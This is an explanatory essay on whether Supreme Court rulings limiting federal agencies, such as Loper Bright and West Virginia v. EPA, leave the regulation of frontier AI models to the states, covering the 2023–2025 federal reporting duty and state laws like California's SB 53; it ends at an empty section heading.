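# Whether Weaker Federal Agencies Shift Frontier AI Rules to the States

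## Federal agency power, the rulings that narrowed it, and frontier AI rules

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and leaves much of their detail to federal agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pollution or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for telephone and internet networks. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has narrowed what these agencies may do under old or vague statutes. Over the same period, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, but Congress has not. Some commentators argue that because the agencies are weaker, writing rules for advanced AI falls to the states. Whether they are right depends partly on law that has little to do with AI, mainly where a federal agency's power comes from and how much of it the Court has taken away.

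### Frontier models and the missing statute

A frontier model is an AI model trained with a very large amount of computing power, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Most of the state statutes set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A developer can estimate this number before the model exists, while tests of what a model can do come later and leave more room for dispute. The measure is crude, though, because engineers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. A model below the threshold may therefore match one that was above it a year or two earlier.

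An agency that regulates power plants or fishing boats oversees many operators and can learn from their small accidents. Only a handful of companies can afford a frontier-size training run. The harms that worry lawmakers most are a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid, and nobody wants to learn from repeated accidents of that kind. The harm could also occur far from the developer's offices. A company in San Francisco trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere, so Ohio residents bear the risk even if no Ohio official has checked the model.

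No federal statute covers frontier models in general. Laws with other purposes still apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission Act, for instance, forbids unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. But a federal agency that wanted to require safety tests before the release of a frontier model would have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote without such models in mind. Its authority would therefore depend largely on how broadly judges interpreted that statute.

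### How an agency makes a binding rule

An agency has only the power that Congress gives it. The Supreme Court described one example, the regulation of internet service, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Congress delegated power to the FCC through the Communications Act of 1934, amended in 1996, which authorised the agency to issue rules with the force of law where the public interest required them for carrying out the Act.

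The agency must then follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies work. For most binding rules, the APA requires notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may submit objections or evidence, and the agency publishes a final rule that explains its reasons and responds to the serious objections. The FCC opened its proceeding on cable internet in September 2000 and issued its ruling in March 2002.

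People harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to set it aside. Many parties did so in the cable case, and a lottery assigned their petitions to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court threw out part of the FCC's ruling, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in June 2005, nearly five years after the FCC opened the proceeding.

Judges give agencies a lot of room on facts and policy choices, and step in mainly when an agency has acted without sensible reasons. They review legal conclusions more strictly, as Bamberger, Boccuzzi and colleagues explain in *After Chevron*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. For forty years, though, agencies had an advantage in court on questions of law as well.

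### Chevron deference

The advantage came from a dispute over the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The EPA had decided to treat all the equipment in a plant as one source of pollution, so that a company could alter a single machine without a new permit. Environmental groups objected, but in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) the Supreme Court sided with the EPA and set out a two-step test.

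Under Chevron deference, judges reviewed an agency's reading of a statute in two steps. They first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had settled the precise question, and if it had, they applied its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's reading so long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the words differently. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), defenders of the doctrine could point to three assumptions behind it: that Congress means an agency to fill the gaps it leaves, that agencies know their subject better than judges do, and that agencies have a better claim to make policy because they answer to elected politicians.

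Chevron deference mattered less often than it might seem, because it changed the result only when a court found the agency's reading reasonable but preferred a different one. Those are the cases in which an agency stretches an old statute to fit a new problem.

### What Loper Bright changed and what it left

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing boat operators had challenged a federal requirement that they pay for the onboard observers who monitored their catch. The appeals court had found the statute ambiguous and, following Chevron, accepted the agency's reading. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion relied on the APA, which directs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and that judges must find it rather than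 accept an agency's reading because it is permissible.

Justice Kagan's dissent gave examples of questions that judges would now have to answer without deferring to agencies, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" and whether the grey squirrels of Washington State are a distinct population under the Endangered Species Act. AI rules could raise similar questions, such as whether a model retrained on new data is a new model. Roberts replied that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting, so it is a fiction to treat each of them as a grant of power to an agency, and that judges can learn from an agency's experts without having to obey them. The first reply seems hard to answer. The second is less reassuring in AI, where the technical vocabulary changes every year and a judge may see one such case in a career.

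Under the ruling, judges may still give an agency's view persuasive weight, as described in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Supreme Court added that an interpretation is especially useful when it dates from about the time of the statute and has stayed the same since. This gives agencies little help with frontier AI, because an agency that announced today that a 1930s statute covers AI models would be offering a new interpretation with no record of consistency.

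Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a statutory term, and judges must then respect that choice. In one of the Court's examples, nuclear operators must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Congress can also use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which give an agency discretion within limits. In both situations, judges decide the limits of the agency's power and check that it reasoned properly within them. A federal AI statute could work the same way, by imposing a duty on developers of "frontier models" and instructing an agency to define and update the term. Loper Bright does not prevent this. The decision constrains agencies much more when they rely on old, loosely written statutes than when they act under a new, carefully written one.

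The Court also said that its past rulings upholding specific agency actions remain binding, including the one on the EPA's bubble. Three days later, however, it ruled that the time limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation first injures the challenger, not when the agency adopts it. Bamberger and colleagues point out that even long-standing rules could therefore face new suits.

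Nobody yet knows how many more cases agencies will lose. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, so the end of Chevron mostly affects the lower courts, which applied the test until then. The Congressional Research Service thought that agencies might lose more often there, but that judges might offset some of those losses by relying on Skidmore or by finding more readily that Congress had delegated authority to an agency. Agency lawyers who expect to lose in court will also advise against proposing rules, and rules that are never proposed are hard to detect.

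### The same words under both tests

The 2005 cable dispute returned to the courts after the Supreme Court overruled Chevron, so courts have applied both tests to the same phrase. The Communications Act imposes heavy duties, such as charging fair prices and opening connections to rivals, on companies that provide a "telecommunications service". Companies that provide an "information service" are exempt from nearly all of these duties. Congress defined the first as "the offering of telecommunications for a fee directly to the public" and the second, roughly, as the offering of a capability to obtain, store or process information using telecommunications.

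In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court considered whether a cable company selling internet access offers a finished product that includes data transmission, or transmission with some extras attached. The Court found the word "offering" ambiguous and, under Chevron, accepted the FCC's choice of the first reading. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the second was plainly right.

The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes how the FCC then used its freedom to choose between the readings, switching three times while the wording of the statute stayed the same. In 2015, under President Obama, the agency switched to the second reading so that it could impose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers may not block or slow down lawful content. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the switch under Chevron. In late 2017, under President Trump, the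 agency switched back, and the same court upheld that as well. In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC returned to the 2015 reading.

Loper Bright came two months after the FCC last switched its classification of internet service. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, read the statutory definitions for itself in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). It held that internet providers offer an information service, because they give customers the capability to retrieve and use information, and that the FCC therefore had no authority for its net neutrality rules. The court did not consider itself bound by the 2005 decision, because that decision upheld a different FCC order. So an order upheld under Chevron may be safe even when a new order based on the same legal theory is not.

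The resulting classification was the one the FCC had defended in 2005, but the agency lost the power to change its reading of the statute. For a fast-moving technology, this has a benefit and a drawback. Companies can plan around a fixed reading because a new administration cannot overturn it by reinterpretation, but if that reading leaves a gap, only Congress can close it. There is also reason to doubt how firm a "best reading" is, since Justice Scalia, a prominent textualist, had found the opposite reading obvious in the same words.

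### The major questions doctrine

When the Sixth Circuit first suspended the net neutrality rules, in August 2024, it gave another reason: the rules probably raised a major question. The major questions doctrine is older than *Loper Bright*, and the Supreme Court first used that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The doctrine also has two steps. Judges first decide whether the case is extraordinary, considering the history and breadth of the power the agency claims and its economic and political significance. If it is, the agency must show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase.

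The facts of that case show what counts as extraordinary. In 2015 the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base such limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which it had always taken to mean running each plant more cleanly. This time the "system" was to shift electricity production across the country from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The agency projected that coal's share of generation would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030, and no existing coal plant could meet the limits without taking part in the shift. The EPA had used this section of the Act only a handful of times since 1970, and Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected carbon trading schemes like those the plan encouraged. The Court, again by six votes to three, called the word "system" an empty vessel when taken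 out of context, and found nothing close to a clear authorisation.

The tariff case made the standing of the major questions doctrine less certain. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 emergency statute that lets the President "regulate" importation. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck them down in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), again by six to three. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the statute did not authorise tariffs but thought ordinary interpretation was enough to show it. The other three justices dissented. The doctrine therefore lacked a majority, though it seemed the best fit for the tariffs, which had already raised more than $200 billion and were the most expensive policy to fail in a case of this type.

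Commentators differ on how much to read into the split. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) called the doctrine "more tenuous" after the ruling, while Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) judged its future far from settled. The second judgment seems safer, because the Court did not overrule West Virginia and lower courts still have to follow it. The doctrine's reach remains open. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would allow no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs, but three votes cannot make that binding, so a President who wanted to rest AI rules on emergency or national security powers would face some uncertainty.

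The split should give agencies little comfort. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected a bold reading of a short phrase without relying on the major questions doctrine. The Sixth Circuit did the same in its final opinion on net neutrality, where it saw no need to decide whether the question was a major one. Since Loper Bright, an agency that stretches a statute must persuade judges that its reading is the best one, even in an ordinary case.

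### Penalties and jury trials

While those rulings concern what an agency may require, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which the Supreme Court decided one day before Loper Bright, concerns how an agency may punish. Congress had allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to seek civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, before a judge who worked for the agency. As Bamberger and colleagues summarise the ruling, this violated the Seventh Amendment right to a jury, which covers many civil cases, because the charges resembled fraud claims under judge-made common law. The SEC can still seek such penalties, but it has to sue in federal court. The Court left standing an older decision that let an agency impose penalties itself for workplace safety violations, where the duties came from statute and had no close common-law equivalent. A federal case that a frontier AI developer lied about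 its safety tests looks a lot like fraud and would probably have to go before a jury, but a case over filing a required report late might not.

### When federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject, or may not regulate it differently. For example, a clause could bar states from requiring safety tests of frontier models. Conflict preemption applies without such a clause when a company cannot obey both laws at once, for example if federal law required it to keep certain test results secret and state law required it to publish them. It also applies when a state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve, a looser test that gives judges more discretion. Courts occasionally also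 find that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room to regulate.

In areas that states have traditionally governed, such as health and safety, courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose is clear. The Supreme Court stated this presumption against preemption in 1947 and has since narrowed it. In 2016 it declined to apply the presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause and relied on the plain wording instead. The presumption therefore helps a state most where Congress has said little.

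A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law, but only within the power that Congress gave the agency, so rulings that narrow that power also narrow the agency's ability to preempt. After the Sixth Circuit's decision, the Congressional Research Service thought it unlikely that the FCC could override the net neutrality laws of California, Washington and New York, because federal appeals courts had held that the agency may not preempt state rules in areas it has no authority to regulate.

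## The argument that weaker agencies leave frontier AI to the states

David Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) contains the most developed version of the shift argument, the claim that court limits on federal agencies move frontier AI rules to the states. He bases his account of AI regulation on the link between an agency's power to regulate and its power to preempt state law. Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, wants the states to have a large part in governing AI, though he does not presume that they will get it right.

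The argument has three steps. The recent rulings make it hard for agencies to regulate AI under old statutes, which leaves gaps in federal law. A federal rule that a court has struck down cannot displace state law, so states face fewer obstacles. And because the rulings limit only federal agencies, states remain free to fill the gaps. Rubenstein wrote about AI of every kind, including facial recognition and hiring software, so applying his argument to frontier models requires some additional reasoning. Several law firms and policy writers made similar but looser forecasts in 2024, soon after Loper Bright.

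### Old statutes and a new technology

Federal agencies had begun to apply old statutes to AI before the ruling. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and two other agencies announced that their existing powers covered automated systems. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips thought new rules might follow. In 2024 the firm told clients that agencies would now have a harder time, because a court could ask whether a statute that predates AI gave the agency any authority over it.

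A dispute about electric motors illustrates the change. The Department of Energy had set efficiency standards for motors of up to three horsepower, under a statute on "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards. Without Chevron deference, a judge would have to decide whether the best reading of "small" includes a three-horsepower motor, and the manufacturers would have a better chance of winning.

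Charlie Bullock's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), written shortly before Loper Bright, explains why AI rules were especially exposed to the loss of that deference. A statute older than a technology is bound to have gaps and ambiguities when an agency applies it to that technology. Courts had also deferred most on technical questions in fast-changing markets, so agencies that regulate AI stood to lose more than most. Rubenstein describes the change as a move from mandatory deference to "maybe deference". He argues that the major questions doctrine weakens these agencies further, because regulating AI is likely to trigger it.

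Much of the effect could occur before any lawsuit, because agency lawyers may become more cautious. In FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws* (2024), Cary Coglianese, a professor of administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, expected the ruling to matter most in this way and warned that officials might propose less ambitious rules. In *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, Amon (2024) feared that this chilling effect would create a "policy vacuum" at a critical time for the technology.

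Agencies can also issue guidance instead of rules, which gives courts fewer occasions to strike it down because guidance isn't binding. In *The Artificial Intelligence Angle*, the employment lawyers Kelley and Malaver-Reyes (2024) thought that agencies might do more of this but doubted that judges would give the guidance much weight. They noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued its AI guidance without a vote of the full commission or public comment, and that the guidance did not cover generative tools. They also noted that a federal judge in an AI discrimination case had not mentioned the commission's brief, but this is weak evidence because judges leave briefs unmentioned for many reasons.

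Rubenstein gives another reason Congress may not close the gap. He argues that Congress could legislate in earlier decades because it could delegate broadly. If the Court now expects Congress to be explicit, an AI statute may be out of date soon after it passes. He probably overstates the difficulty, because Congress can still leave the definitions to an agency. But it would have to name the agency, and Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told FedScoop that no single agency has that job.

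One law-firm note, JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation*, called reports of the agencies' demise exaggerated, because the Court had left alone the powers Congress delegated to them. The effect on a particular rule therefore depends on the statute behind it.

### An audit rule under an old statute

Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to let outside auditors examine it and the company's safety practices, and fix any serious fault they found. The department would have to find authority for the rule in an existing statute.

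The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President act to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the President to require reports and to "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this section to propose a more modest rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company planning a large enough training run in the next six months would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered cybersecurity and the results of red-team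 tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The bureau argued that the government needed to know whether models were reliable enough for military equipment and whether an enemy could use them to develop weapons. President Biden had required the reporting in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No court ruled on the proposal.

The bureau's proposal required reports but no tests or audits, so the hypothetical rule goes well beyond it. Rubenstein goes through the factors of the major questions doctrine for AI rules in general, but he does not apply the doctrine to an audit rule.

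**Economic weight.** An audit costs little next to a training run, and the rule would apply to only a handful of companies, so the cost of compliance would be tiny compared with that of a national shift away from coal or tariffs on nearly every country's goods. Rubenstein suggests a wider measure, because AI connects markets and a rule for one part of the industry can affect many others. If an audit held up a release, it would delay every business waiting to use the model. The result on this factor therefore depends on whether a judge counts the auditors' fees or the value of the delayed product.

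The department would almost certainly lose on political salience. When the Supreme Court rejected President Biden's student loan forgiveness plan in 2023, it cited 80 bills on the subject as evidence of the issue's political importance. When Amon wrote, members of Congress had introduced close to 100 AI bills that session, and Congress had passed none. Rubenstein thinks it would be extremely easy to find a pending AI bill to cite. The test is harsh because it treats Congress's failure to agree on any bill as a reason to doubt power that an earlier Congress may have granted.

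*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) found that the government had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. One of them, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department could cite it to show that AI has long been within the Act's scope, but a challenger could cite it to show that the power had been used only to require a single report, never to impose a continuing duty or an audit. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush criticised even the surveys, saying that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would intrude on the lives of business owners and workers.

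Rubenstein also warns that a sceptical judge can take an agency's long silence as a sign that it never had the authority, even if the agency explains that it always did and chose not to use it. Agencies cannot easily claim that they had nothing to regulate, because machine learning was in wide use years before the current models.

If the rule raised a major question, the department would need clear congressional authorisation. Section 705 gives clearer authorisation than most old statutes. Bullock quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who called the section "clearly written" and said it gives strong authority. The Act defines national defence broadly, including homeland security and critical infrastructure. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that an emergency statute should not serve non-emergency purposes. Bullock considered this a reasonable policy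 objection but a weak legal one, because presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from arms production.

Section 705 covers reports and inspections, however, and the hypothetical rule does more. A judge could accept that Commerce officials may read a developer's test records and visit its offices, but would be much less likely to read "inspection" as including a power to make a company hire private auditors, fix the problems they find and wait before selling its product. A rule that only collected information would have a fair chance in court, but one that delayed a release would probably fail, even before judges who dislike the major questions doctrine, because it would resemble a licence and section 705 grants no licensing power.

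Loper Bright would weaken the department's authority here less than Rubenstein's general account suggests. Section 705 contains the words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and the Court said that such language lets an agency choose within limits. The department would have difficulty with those limits, but judges also enforced them under Chevron when a statute was clear.

A court can strike down a rule only if somebody sues, so a rule that the regulated companies accept may stand for years on doubtful authority. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the reporting rule could challenge it, and the leading developers had not objected to mandatory reports as such. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Developers would be less willing to accept an audit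 that could stop a product launch.

### Rules that cannot displace state law

Suppose a developer does sue and wins. Rubenstein then argues that only valid federal law can preempt state law. He cites *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Supreme Court rejected a US Attorney General's rule aimed at doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted suicide law. The rule was invalid, so Oregon's law stood.

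The audit rule would work the same way. Suppose it barred developers from publishing the auditors' findings, while a state required publication. If the federal rule were valid, it would override the state law. Once a court struck the rule down, the company would have to publish. The judgment would also keep the department from issuing much the same rule again until Congress gave it the authority. Rubenstein calls this a partial win for industry, because a company that escapes a federal duty may be left with a state duty that costs more. He thinks companies and their lobbyists too often overlook this trade-off.

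Guidance cannot preempt state law, because the Constitution makes only federal "Laws" supreme. The best-known federal document on AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a set of voluntary practices and displaces no state law. An executive order generally does not either, because it directs the government and not private companies. An agency that turns to guidance to avoid lawsuits therefore gives up its power to override state law.

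Agencies can also influence preemption by interpreting statutes. The US Copyright Office, for example, reads the Copyright Act as denying protection to AI-generated material, while an Arkansas law grants some property rights in such material. Whether the federal Act displaces the Arkansas law depends on what the Act means. Before 2024, a judge in such a case could face conflicting rules, because Chevron favoured the agency's reading and the presumption against preemption favoured the state. Now the judge interprets the Act without having to defer to the agency.

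Kamaile Turčan (2025), in *The Bogeyman of Environmental Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from environmental law. She considered *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* together with *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), in which the Court required very clear language from Congress before the EPA could regulate many wetlands. Going further than Rubenstein, she argues that if an agency needs a clear statement from Congress to regulate, it should also need one to displace state law, and that courts should stop inferring preemption from an agency's rules when Congress has not mentioned it.

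Turčan also doubts that the Court will be so consistent. In the environmental cases, limiting the agency reduced the burden on business, but the same principles would increase that burden when a state imposes it. She asks whether the justices care about the structure of government or about lighter regulation, and sees the climate lawsuits that states and cities have brought against oil companies as the test. The doubt also applies to AI. Rubenstein concedes that courts apply the presumption against preemption erratically, and that a state law on the most powerful models affects national interests as well as local safety. He finds it far from clear that the presumption would apply to such a law.

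The rulings also change less for the states than they first appear to, because no binding federal rule on frontier models has existed for courts to strike down. They mostly remove a future threat. An administration that disliked state AI laws might want an agency to issue a light national rule that displaced them, but the agency would need the same clear authority for that as it would to require strict audits. Goodman noted in 2024 that most people discussing Loper Bright pictured conservative judges restraining an administration that wanted to regulate, and that the administration's position could easily flip.

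### Why the rulings do not bind state agencies

Each of the rulings depends on federal law that does not govern the states' own agencies. Loper Bright interpreted the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies. The major questions doctrine is a way of reading federal statutes to determine what Congress authorised. If California's legislature gives a power to a state agency, California's courts have the final word on how far it extends. Jarkesy relied on the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury, which the Supreme Court has never applied to the states. Many state constitutions have their own jury right, but state courts decide its scope.

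Kelley and Malaver-Reyes concluded that state agencies "may" have more power over AI than federal ones, because some states still require their judges to defer to state agencies, under a statute or earlier decisions. But their own case study, Colorado, is a counterexample. The Colorado Supreme Court declined in 2021 to defer to a state agency's interpretation of a statute, so the attorney general, whom Colorado's AI law directs to write rules, can expect no deference either. State practice varies a good deal, so this part of the argument shows only that states may choose their own approach.

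A stronger version of the argument depends less on state agencies. A state legislature can write the duties into the statute itself, as California did when it required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, so no agency has to stretch an old law. States also have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, while Congress can use only the powers the Constitution lists. As Rubenstein writes, federal law can preempt state law but the absence of federal law cannot. A state legislature could require the audits in the hypothetical rule, subject to the other constitutional limits on state laws.

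This comparison is uneven, though, because it sets a new state statute against a federal agency's use of an old one. A new federal statute on audits would also avoid most of the difficulty, so the rulings favour the states only if Congress does not legislate and a federal agency would otherwise have acted.

### What the argument predicts

The rulings could leave room for state laws without causing states to pass them. Rubenstein's legal analysis mainly supports the claim that they leave room. He describes gaps that states "can fill" and treats politics as a separate obstacle to federal regulation. Fisher Phillips came closer to claiming that the rulings cause state laws when it forecast that ever more states would act because federal agencies would be "hamstrung" in setting a national baseline.

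The causal claim can be tested. If it is right, courts should have struck down binding federal AI rules because the agencies lacked authority, or agencies should have narrowed or dropped planned rules on legal advice. States should then have passed laws on the subjects those rules would have covered. One would also expect the sponsors of those laws to mention the weakness of the agencies, and states to be less active where an agency has a clear and recent statute to rely on. Companies that claim federal preemption should lose when they can cite only an invalid federal rule or federal guidance.

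The forecasters hedged their predictions. Fisher Phillips reminded clients that a federal rule binds them until a court overturns it, and that even then the ruling may cover only some places or cases. The firm also acknowledged that states were already in the lead. By then, nineteen had passed consumer privacy laws, and Colorado and Utah had enacted AI laws. Amon thought the loss of Chevron would matter less for AI than in fields where agencies had relied on it for decades. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* (2024), which called AI perhaps the field most affected, conceded that no federal agency had specific authority over AI.

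Rubenstein predicts that courts will probably invalidate "many" federal AI regulations, though he writes that the major questions doctrine is unsettled and that whether any one rule survives depends on its circumstances. By his own count, only a handful of these regulations existed. They covered matters such as Medicare plans, medical devices and the impersonation of businesses, and none set safety requirements for frontier models. His prediction is therefore mostly about rules that agencies had not yet written.

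The hardest part of the argument to test is the claim about rules that agencies never propose, because an agency may decline to propose a rule for many reasons. An agency's lawyers can restrain it only if its leaders want to regulate, so the most useful evidence comes from an administration that did. President Biden remained in office for almost seven months after Loper Bright, and his Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule eleven weeks after the ruling. This suggests that the ruling did not deter the department from acting. But the rule required only reporting and relied on one of the clearest statutes available, which is also what a cautious lawyer would have recommended.

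## The argument that Congress and the White House left the gap, not the courts

A rival to the shift argument holds that no federal agency had clear power over frontier models, so the Supreme Court had little to take away. Congress could have granted that power but passed no statute. The Biden administration used an older law to collect information from developers, and the Trump administration dropped that effort in 2025 because it wanted fewer rules for AI companies. On this account, states acted because elected officials in Washington had not. If this is right, the country would have no federal frontier AI rule today even if the Court had kept Chevron deference.

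### An early sceptic

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made several of these points in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published within a week of Loper Bright. He agreed with the ruling but expected its effects to take years to appear, and perhaps to be smaller than others forecast, because Chevron deference had been losing importance for a decade. He told readers who hoped or feared that the ruling would affect SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models then before the legislature, that it had little or no bearing on a state regulator acting under state law.

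The early state cases mostly support him. In *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2025), Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas, examined the 28 state-court decisions that cited the ruling in its first six months. State judges generally treated it as irrelevant to their own administrative law, and Hawaii's supreme court condemned it. The most receptive courts were in states that had never deferred to their agencies or had already stopped. The ruling could still have some influence, because state administrative law borrows heavily from federal law, and judges in Indiana and North Carolina cited the ruling while their states were changing their rules on deference.

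Ball thought the ruling would do some harm. He prefers applying existing laws to AI over writing new ones, and he thought agencies would now find that harder because judges would interpret the same statutes inconsistently. He also worried that agencies would turn to soft law, meaning guidance, standards and voluntary agreements that no one is legally bound to follow. His example was the Biden administration's reporting duty for frontier developers. He thought the Defense Production Act plainly allowed the duty, but it troubled him that officials and companies were handling frontier AI by email. An official could suggest that a company hold back a model until after an election, and only the company would have standing to sue.

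### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The reporting duty was the only federal attempt to oversee frontier developers in general. President Biden created it on October 30, 2023, in an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how the weights were guarded, and the results of red-team tests.

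The order's reporting duty applied to any training run above 10^26 operations and to owning a very large computing cluster, defined as one with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would need a little under twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Because the duty also covered clusters, officials could learn of a company's computing capacity before it began training.

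On January 26, 2024, five months before Loper Bright, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models, without waiting for a formal rule. The rule it proposed in September 2024 would have made the survey a standing obligation. According to the Federal Register text, companies would have had to send the quarterly notices, complete any incomplete answers within 14 days, and clarify any unclear ones within seven. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. The questions on red-team tests would have covered biological weapons, attacks on software, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

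The rule would have placed a small burden on companies. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and estimated that all of them together would spend 5,000 hours a year on paperwork. It noted that the computing threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The rule would have informed officials but not the public, because the Defense Production Act kept companies' answers confidential unless the President decided that secrecy harmed the national defence.

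In its proposal, the department declared that the rule had no "federalism implications", the government's term for substantial effects on the states. Even if the department had finished the rule and judges had upheld it, states would very probably have remained free to demand tests or published safety plans. The rule would have created a federal source of information, but it contained little that could displace state law.

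The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The revocation left in place the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that had delegated the Act's information-gathering power to the Commerce Department. The department could therefore have kept asking for the same reports, but the new President had no wish to use the power in this way, and the department never finalised the rule.

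### Which came first

Colorado's AI act and California's SB 1047 both predate Loper Bright, so neither can have been a response to it. Colorado's governor signed the state's act on May 17, 2024, six weeks before the ruling. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in California that February, and the state Senate had passed it by the end of May. The California bill is the closer evidence because Colorado's act concerns AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models as such.

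A broader version of the claim, based on the Supreme Court's general direction since 2022, is consistent with the dates. The major questions doctrine had been in force under that name since June 2022, before any of these bills. The Court agreed in May 2023 to reconsider Chevron, so a well-advised legislator could have expected the outcome. But this version needs evidence that state lawmakers were paying attention to the Court's direction.

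The change of President fits the timing of the state laws somewhat better than Loper Bright does. The federal reporting duty was still in force while California debated SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, three months after Loper Bright. He signed a different frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. But Newsom had other reasons for the veto, chiefly the bill's design, and two laws are a small sample.

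### Reasons that state officials gave

The governors' own explanations point mostly to Congress. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act with reservations, writing to the legislature that he worried about a patchwork of state laws with different duties and hoped for a federal law that would replace it. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone, especially if Congress did not act, but he wanted any state law to rest on better evidence about the risks. When he signed SB 53, his office presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact a sensible AI policy. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the RAISE Act included a similar complaint that the federal government was lagging behind.

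The California legislature's findings in SB 53 focus on the models and the companies. Lawmakers cited the possibility of catastrophic harm and observed that large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but inconsistently. That inconsistency is a reason for a legal duty whether federal agencies are strong or weak.

Blaming Congress is also politically easy, because voters understand its inaction far more readily than a change in how judges read the Administrative Procedure Act. A governor whose lawyers had Loper Bright in mind might still leave it out of an announcement. Hochul's complaint is broad enough to cover agencies as well. Committee analyses or sponsors' memos that discussed the rulings would be stronger evidence for the shift argument than a governor's silence is against it. Still, the three governors' public statements give no sign that the courts influenced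 their decisions.

### How agencies have fared in court since 2024

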